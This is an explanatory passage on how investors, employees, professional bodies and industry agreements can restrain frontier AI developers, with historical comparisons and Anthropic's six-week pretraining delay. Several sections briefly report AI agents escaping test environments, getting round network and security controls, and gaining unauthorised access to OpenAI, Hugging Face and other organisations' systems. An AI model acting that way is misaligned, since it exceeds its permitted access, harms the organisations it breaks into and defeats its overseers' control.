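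The disadvantage is that a certified developer would no longer have to pay for that harm, so its insurer would have no reason to help prevent it. Safety against misuse would then depend heavily on how strict the certifiers were, and they might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this.

### Selling shares in protest

Investors who object to a company can divest, or sell its shares. Another investor buys the shares, so divestment takes no money out of the company. It works, if at all, by lowering the share price. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, so its cost of capital (the return that investors demand) is higher and new projects are more expensive.

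This effect is usually tiny. If some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the others have to hold more of them than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. A simplified formula for the increase is

P × h/(1 − h) × m × (1 − r²).

P is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, h is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own the targeted companies' shares, and m is those companies' share of the market. The correlation r measures how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. If r is high, other investors can easily hold the targeted shares in place of others and need little extra return to do so.

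Suppose P is 6 per cent, investors with a tenth of all invested wealth avoid AI developers' shares, the developers make up 3 per cent of the market, and r is 0.7. The developers' cost of capital would rise by about 0.01 percentage points, or $10 million a year on $100 billion of capital. The formula assumes that the shares are no more volatile than the market. If they were twice as volatile, the effect would be four times as large, but still only 0.04 percentage points.

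The finance researchers Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reached a similar conclusion from real data on American shares that ethical investors avoided. They estimated in 2021 that divestment had raised the affected companies' cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. Ethical investors would have needed to control more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth to raise it by one percentage point.

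Refusing to take part in a new funding round is more direct, because the company then has to find the money elsewhere. This could matter for OpenAI, which was still losing money in late 2026. But so far other investors have been eager to replace anyone who refuses. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors can take risk into account when they value a company, but more often they value it for its speed. Investors who funded data centres expecting rapid growth could lose heavily if a developer slowed down.

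Tomei and colleagues use BP's 2010 oil spill to illustrate how investors restrain companies. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the spill, which gave other oil companies a strong reason to be careful. But investors had not priced in the danger beforehand, and a similar reaction after an AI catastrophe might come too late.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can also keep their shares and try to change a company's policy. In the United States they can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, usually asking for a report, but the board does not normally have to follow the result. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. The proposals won about 37 per cent of the vote at Apple and 43 per cent at Netflix. Boards sometimes make concessions when a vote is this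 close, but these proposals were mainly about issues such as workers' rights and discrimination.

Founders with special shares can defeat any shareholder proposal. At Meta in 2024, about 17 per cent of votes supported a proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled about 61 per cent of the votes, so if he voted against it, more than two fifths of the other votes were in favour.

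Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage. A single special share gives them a majority of the votes, however many ordinary shares other people buy. An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally appoints most of the board. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside investors cannot. According to Anthropic's filing, its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

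Investors who first bought shares in Anthropic's November 2026 sale must also hold them for at least a year before they can submit a proposal at the company's annual meeting. By comparison, Anthropic released both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in less than three months.

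## Professional codes and employees' refusal

Employees can pressure an AI developer that ignores its customers and shareholders, because the company needs their skills to train its models. Doctors, lawyers and some engineers work under professional codes, and breaking them can end a career. AI researchers have no such code, so their power depends mostly on how hard they are to replace and how many colleagues join them.

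### What gives a professional code force

A doctor's code is enforceable mainly because of licensing. American states license doctors, and practising without a licence is a crime. A state board can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence for serious misconduct. Patients can also sue for negligence. Courts then compare the doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done, so the profession's standards affect who pays damages.

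Lawyers and licensed engineers have duties that override their employer's instructions. An American lawyer must withdraw from a case if continuing would mean breaking the law or the profession's rules. An engineer who puts a personal seal on the drawings for a bridge takes responsibility for them. If a manager overrules that engineer and lives are at risk, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

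A licence also makes refusal more effective. If an engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, the company has to find another licensed engineer, who would risk the same penalties by approving it.

Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, and no board can bar a reckless researcher from the field. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, puts the public good first, but membership is voluntary and an expelled member could keep working at OpenAI. According to Kremer's course notes, *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, early codes like ACM's listed violations and threatened sanctions. A more recent booklet from ACM emphasises case studies, advice and teaching.

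Many engineers are in a similar position, because American states generally exempt those who work for manufacturers from licensing. Professional status did not give Volkswagen's engineers the power to stop the company from cheating on emissions tests with software that detected when a car was being tested. Some objected, but the company carried on (NSPE, 2024).

### Does reading a code change decisions?

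McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) found that telling people to consider ACM's code had no detectable effect on their ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, they gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, told some of them to consider the code, and compared their answers with those of a control group.

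The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size, it would have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations on any one scenario about half the time. The participants also faced no penalty for a bad answer and no manager pressing them to give one. The result is good evidence that reading a code does not have a large effect on people's decisions, but it does not show that an enforced code would fail.

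News stories may influence developers more than professional codes do. Study participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same thing, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews software research. But people who follow such stories may already have cared more about ethics.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 publicly reported cases in which organisations abandoned an AI system, and also surveyed people who work on AI. In 77 of the cases the system was already in use, though a public database would probably miss projects that employees had quietly stopped at an early stage. Organisations gave up systems because of ethical objections, but also because of cost, poor data, weak performance or legal worries. An engineer who wants to stop a dangerous project may therefore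 have more success by also showing that it is expensive or does not work.

### Codes for professionals who use AI

Lawyers who use AI remain bound by their profession's rules. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 explained how those rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently, and check its output as carefully as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the client's contract is not enough. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities can discipline lawyers under rules similar to those it interprets.

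These duties affect what developers sell. A law firm cannot easily use a product that trains on its clients' documents, so a supplier that wants law firms as customers has to offer one that does not.

However, a lawyer's duties are mainly to clients and the courts. Under Opinion 512, lawyers have no reason to ask how a developer protects its model weights or tests unreleased models. Confidentiality can also conflict with safety, as when Anthropic began storing prompts for 30 days to detect misuse of Claude Fable 5. A bar association could forbid its members to use models that outsiders had not tested for dangerous abilities, but the ban would burden its members to protect mostly other people.

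### The bargaining power of scarce skills

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so losing a team of them can delay a model's release. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost OpenAI $660 million, or about $50 million a week. If the resignation of 30 researchers would cause a week's delay, the company would lose less by giving up a $10 million contract to keep them, but it would not give up the model to avoid that delay.

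OpenAI's staff showed how strong this power can be in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had prevailed over a board with full legal authority over the company. But employees do not always use their power in favour of caution. OpenAI's staff restored a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, and many of them stood to profit from a planned share sale.

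Speaking publicly is riskier for employees than for customers. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter criticising the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Anonymity protects employees from retaliation but makes it harder for executives to tell whether anyone they need might leave.

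Researchers may lose their bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. A walkout would do less harm to a developer that needs fewer people to train its next model.

### Project Maven and "We Will Not Be Divided"

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

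Google executives told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, a small amount for the company, although internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The protest therefore changed what Google did without stopping the Pentagon from getting its analysis.

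In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting its AI principles, Google dropped their ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. Its employees also had more reason to fear protesting by then, because Google had fired about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" addressed the weakness that Maven had exposed. It invited employees of both Google and OpenAI to sign, so that neither company would take over work the other refused. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that its rival would agree first. They argued that this could work only while employees did not know one another's views, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

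Such a letter can help start a social norm if readers trust the signatures. The organisers checked that every signatory worked at one of the companies but let people hide their names from the public. When the letter had about 450 signatures, roughly half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

By 28 February, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The table compares the two protests, using the February count to estimate each company's share.

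| | Project Maven, 2018 | "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who signed | About 5% at Google | About 0.3% at Google's parent company and 1% at OpenAI |
| Main demand | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | Refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight |
| Resignations | About a dozen | At least one at OpenAI |
| First response | Google let the contract expire | OpenAI signed a contract, then tightened it |

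On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, Altman told employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Staff pressure probably helped to tighten the agreement's surveillance terms afterwards. But the letter had asked the companies to stand together, and OpenAI made the agreement while the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing the government's terms.

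Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

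At Google, more than 100 AI employees had separately asked Dean for the same limits on the company's Gemini models, according to The Decoder. In April, more than 560 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers signed. After two months of petitions, Google was still negotiating a classified agreement and, according to the same article, was close to reaching one.

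The Maven protesters probably won more because a much larger share of the staff signed and because Google could safely give up the contract. By 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms risked losing far more than one contract.

### Mathematicians against AI companies

Mathematicians have no licensing board, but they have strong norms that authors should understand their proofs, check them and take responsibility for them. In 2026 AI companies began publishing proofs that nobody had yet understood, and mathematicians outside the companies tried to hold them to these norms.

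Mathematicians' first joint attempt at a professional code on AI was the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025. It reserves credit for humans and calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. It also seeks to hold companies that collaborate with mathematicians to academic standards, according to Leiden University (2026), and advises mathematicians to consider the ethical consequences of their work and act on them, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

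The dispute grew after OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that, within weeks, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other open problems.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that mathematicians solve famous problems to understand mathematics better, and that using these problems as a benchmark for AI harms the field. They wrote that companies often rushed to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas or citing the earlier work behind them.

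More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, declined to. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), arguing that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that a community can learn to interpret AI's proofs as it has other proofs too long for one person to absorb.

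OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Gowers joined it, as did Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' behaviour if they refused to say how to improve it, but he acknowledges that the companies could ignore the group's advice.

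The group consulted mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, then recommends how to publish the results if they continue. A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems and said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares some of the requests with what OpenAI did, based on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and an analysis by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), *On mass-produced math*.

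| What AGMAI requested | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page while exploring alternatives |
| Put proofs into a form that a computer can check, where possible | Did so completely for 42% of the problems |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
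| Disclose how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Published figures showing about 4,000 attempts |
| Pay for work to help people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI met the less demanding requests, at least in part. Publishing figures on failed attempts takes little work and makes the successes easier to interpret. But OpenAI rejected the request to stop, arguing that testing its internal models on mathematics helps it build tools for scientists.

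The Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of AI companies, concluded that cooperation had failed. Its *Statements* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and instead recommended lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

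OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced major results in mathematics, computer science and physics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. On their advice, it published the mathematics immediately, arranged for outside researchers to interpret the computer science, and held back the physics while experts decided how to release it.

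OpenAI had consulted more people, but it had chosen the experts itself. Researchers who spoke to The Verge were excited by the discoveries but annoyed by how the experts were chosen. AGMAI had recommended that mathematicians, not AI companies, direct the work of understanding AI's results.

The mathematicians changed how OpenAI publishes its work. Hairer says the company's response to the declaration led to the creation of AGMAI, and OpenAI credits the group's advice for some of its later choices. The evidence of influence is weaker for most of the consumer campaigns, because the company never named the pressure as a reason.

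But the mathematicians did not stop the practice they objected to, at OpenAI or elsewhere. On 20 November Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and called for democratic oversight of AI companies.

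Mathematicians have little that a developer needs. They can refuse to interpret a company's proofs or speak at its conferences, but its model can keep solving problems without them, and a famous solution impresses investors and the public even if mathematicians dislike how the company found it. The profession has more power over its own members. The Harvard summit suggested changes to how departments review and hire mathematicians. These don't matter to OpenAI, but they do matter to a young researcher looking for a job.

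### Who replaces the people who leave?

A researcher who resigns over safety may make the company less safe. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom care strongly about safety. If 100 of those 300 resign and only ten of their replacements share their concern, the number who care strongly falls to 210. The staff are then less likely to object to the next dangerous decision, and the company may train its models almost as quickly as before.

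This objection is serious, but it leaves out the work researchers do while they stay. Someone who argues for caution in meetings may spend the rest of the week making the company's models more powerful. Replacements for the best researchers may also be less able or take months to find. If managers know that nobody will resign, they can safely ignore staff objections.

Former employees can also take what they know to officials with the legal power to act on it. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged California's attorney general to protect the control that OpenAI's nonprofit had over its business (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. The letter was only one of many objections to the company's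 plans.

Resigning is most likely to help if a researcher is hard to replace, if colleagues will follow, or if the researcher can tell the public or the authorities something important. A junior member of a safety team who would leave quietly probably does more good by staying.

Employees who refuse are much harder to replace when the law limits who can do the job. In February 2006 California planned to execute Michael Morales by lethal injection, and a federal judge required the state to involve qualified medical professionals. Two anaesthetists withdrew on ethical grounds hours beforehand. Because the order limited who could replace them and the state could not find a licensed professional willing to inject the drug, it postponed the execution. California has not executed anyone since. Other states have continued to carry out lethal injections, some with medical staff whose names they keep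 secret.

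## Self-restraint by researchers and by industries

Restraint is more likely to succeed when everyone able to do the work holds back together, because nobody is left to take over. But each participant could gain by carrying on while the others wait. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and American nuclear operators have policed one another since 1979. But an agreement not to create gene-edited babies lasted only three years before a scientist in China broke it. In 2026 AI developers began to talk publicly about slowing down together, though they have more to gain from breaking ranks than the biologists or the nuclear operators did.

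### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg put the experiment off.

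In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, which lasted about seven months.

The pause was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for these experiments, and several of the people who could have done them had signed the letter. Waiting delayed a biologist's work by some months, but rivals were waiting too, and plenty of other genetic research could continue.

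In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Many participants had arrived opposed to restrictions. On the third evening lawyers explained that a researcher whose organism made somebody ill could be sued, and some participants later recalled that this changed the mood. The organisers had also made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

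The Asilomar agreement carried no penalties. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, so researchers who broke them could lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and a senior post.

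The NIH rules did not bind companies that took no federal money, though most companies said they would follow them voluntarily. The rules also restricted some methods more than others. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team that used natural human DNA had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules barely restricted, and made the insulin first. From 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than biologists had feared.

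### Heritable gene editing

By 2015 a cheap new tool called CRISPR had made it possible to edit the genes of a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use. They concluded that laboratory research on embryos could continue.

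In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. But several researchers in the United States had known something of He's plans beforehand and had not warned the public. At least one of them had heard about the pregnancy months earlier.

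China had no law that clearly made the experiment a crime. Its 2003 guidelines barred using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but set no clear penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and found that the team had forged ethical approval documents. China later changed its criminal law to cover such experiments.

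The punishment probably deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to implant edited embryos, but the country's health ministry called it premature, and no births are known to have followed. The 2015 consensus did not stop a scientist who expected to become famous by going first, but the threat of prison and a ruined career seems to have made going first less attractive.

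Since 2025 companies have been pursuing embryo editing openly. Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, has a similar aim. Laboratory research does not break the 2015 consensus, and Preventive said it would not proceed unless the method proved safe. But a start-up that has spent its investors' money on embryo editing will find it harder than a university professor to conclude that nobody should use it. In May 2025 three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children could inherit. American law already blocks clinical trials, because Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for them, but a company could look for a more permissive country.

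### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies everywhere came under suspicion. In 1988 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code on pollution, accident prevention and openness with neighbours. Members had to adopt the code, but for more than a decade no outsider checked whether they followed it, and the association did not expel companies for breaking it.

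The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from more than 3,000 American factories between 1987 and 1996. They took the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

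King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined for the reputation and left the effort to others. Members may instead have become more honest in their reports, which would make them look worse. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which compared members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, also found that membership raised pollution, by about 16 per cent.

The same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two thirds. Their results are compatible, because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while routine emissions appear in a database that few people read. Member companies therefore had much more reason to help one another prevent another Bhopal than to care about one another's emissions.

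Nuclear operators built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The accident had hurt every company with a reactor, and another might have ended the industry. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants, then grades it. Chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with their peers'.

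INPO also gets help from more powerful organisations. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. It closed Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, in March 1987 after learning that control room operators had slept on duty. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years without much effect. After the closure, INPO told the company's directors that their managers had failed, and the top executives soon left.

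Federal law also makes the operators pay for one another's accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every owner must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the total could reach about $15 billion.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the regulator had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Inspections by both organisations failed to stop years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

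### When breaking the agreement pays

Money is not everything to a scientist or a chief executive, but a simple calculation explains much of the difference between these cases. A company that cares only about its own gains will keep an agreement if

g < q × F + x × A.

Here g is what the company gains by breaking the agreement, q is the chance that others find out, and F is what it then loses, either through a fine or because its rivals stop holding back too. Breaking the agreement raises the chance of an accident by x, and A is the part of the accident's cost that the company would bear.

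Suppose an AI developer could earn $500 million by skipping a month of safety tests it had promised to do. It has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost it $2 billion, and skipping the tests adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost it $100 billion. The expected cost of skipping is $200 million plus $100 million, which is less than the gain, so the company skips the tests. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 25 per cent, the expected cost would be $600 million and the company would do the tests.

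Shared liability matters mainly because it gives the other members a reason to watch for skipped tests. If an accident would cost each of nine rivals $10 billion, and one company's skipped tests raise the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, each rival's expected loss rises by $10 million. Together, the rivals could justify spending up to $90 million to make sure the tests are done. Companies that lose nothing from a rival's accident have little reason to pay for inspections or confront the rival.

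The table compares the cases on five conditions that make the calculation come out in favour of restraint.

| | Recombinant DNA | Embryo editing | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | No, many clinics could try | No, well over 100 companies | A few dozen | Yes |
| Visible breaches | Mostly | Often only after a birth | Accidents yes, pollution less so | Yes, through inspections | Rarely |
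| Low cost of waiting | Yes | For most scientists | Varied | Mostly | No |
| Shared cost of one member's accident | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation and money | Mainly reputation |
| Enforcer in reserve | Funders, from 1976 | Courts in some countries | None at first | Regulator and insurer | Weak |

### Why AI developers find it harder to wait

There are so few frontier developers that their chief executives could agree on a joint policy in one phone call if competition law allowed it. Competition law, which did not constrain the biologists of 1974, generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has sought an antitrust waiver from the US government for this reason, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

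A developer that waits also falls behind its competitors, and this disadvantage may increase. AI models now do a growing share of the work of building better models, so a developer that gets ahead can use its lead to move faster still. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone, but did not ask their employers to stop.

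Breaches would be hard for outsiders to see because training happens inside the company. Even the developer may not understand what its systems are doing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

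The OpenAI incident prompted some of the mutual concern among AI developers that Three Mile Island prompted among nuclear operators. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, are not legally required to contribute to the cost of one another's accidents.

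In his September essay, Amodei separated what one company could do alone from what needed agreement. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Common limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually among governments, including China's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluator access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction.

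Evaluators inside the companies would make breaches easier to see, which would raise q in the formula, but they would not by themselves raise F. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that, with most AI developers, an outsider can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. INPO's inspectors can't close a plant either, but the regulator that backs them can.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

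Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic filed the papers for its share sale and warned investors in them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. However, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company would admit evaluators unilaterally but thought the rest of the plan useful only if the whole industry took part. This was consistent with its weakened safety policy, which made any pause depend on what competitors did.

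Five weeks later Anthropic alone slowed down slightly, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that the company had moved this stage from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and that no accident had prompted it.

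Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly.

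The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, then use those methods when pretraining starts. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. If a model arrives six weeks late, Anthropic could lose customers and a rival could take the lead, but the delay might barely change how soon somebody builds a dangerous system.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table shows estimates of how much such waits would delay later milestones, from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

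| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. Lifland assumes that developers observe the wait throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. All of these estimates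 are well below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

The length of the pretraining delay is an incomplete measure of its value, since its purpose was to protect the next model better. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report. If those repairs stop a thief from copying the model, the delay will have been far more useful than its three-day length suggests. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the repairs would prevent such a theft.

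### How rivals and investors responded

OpenAI replied within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). They proposed shared standards but did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

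OpenAI had already slowed down at times, though. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. Each of these two leading developers has still briefly held back without a binding agreement, which suggests that they can bear the disadvantage of a short delay.

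Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected the six-week delay to cost little, or valued a lower risk of theft or accidents. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's directors would find it hard to argue from this episode that investors won't tolerate a delay of that length.

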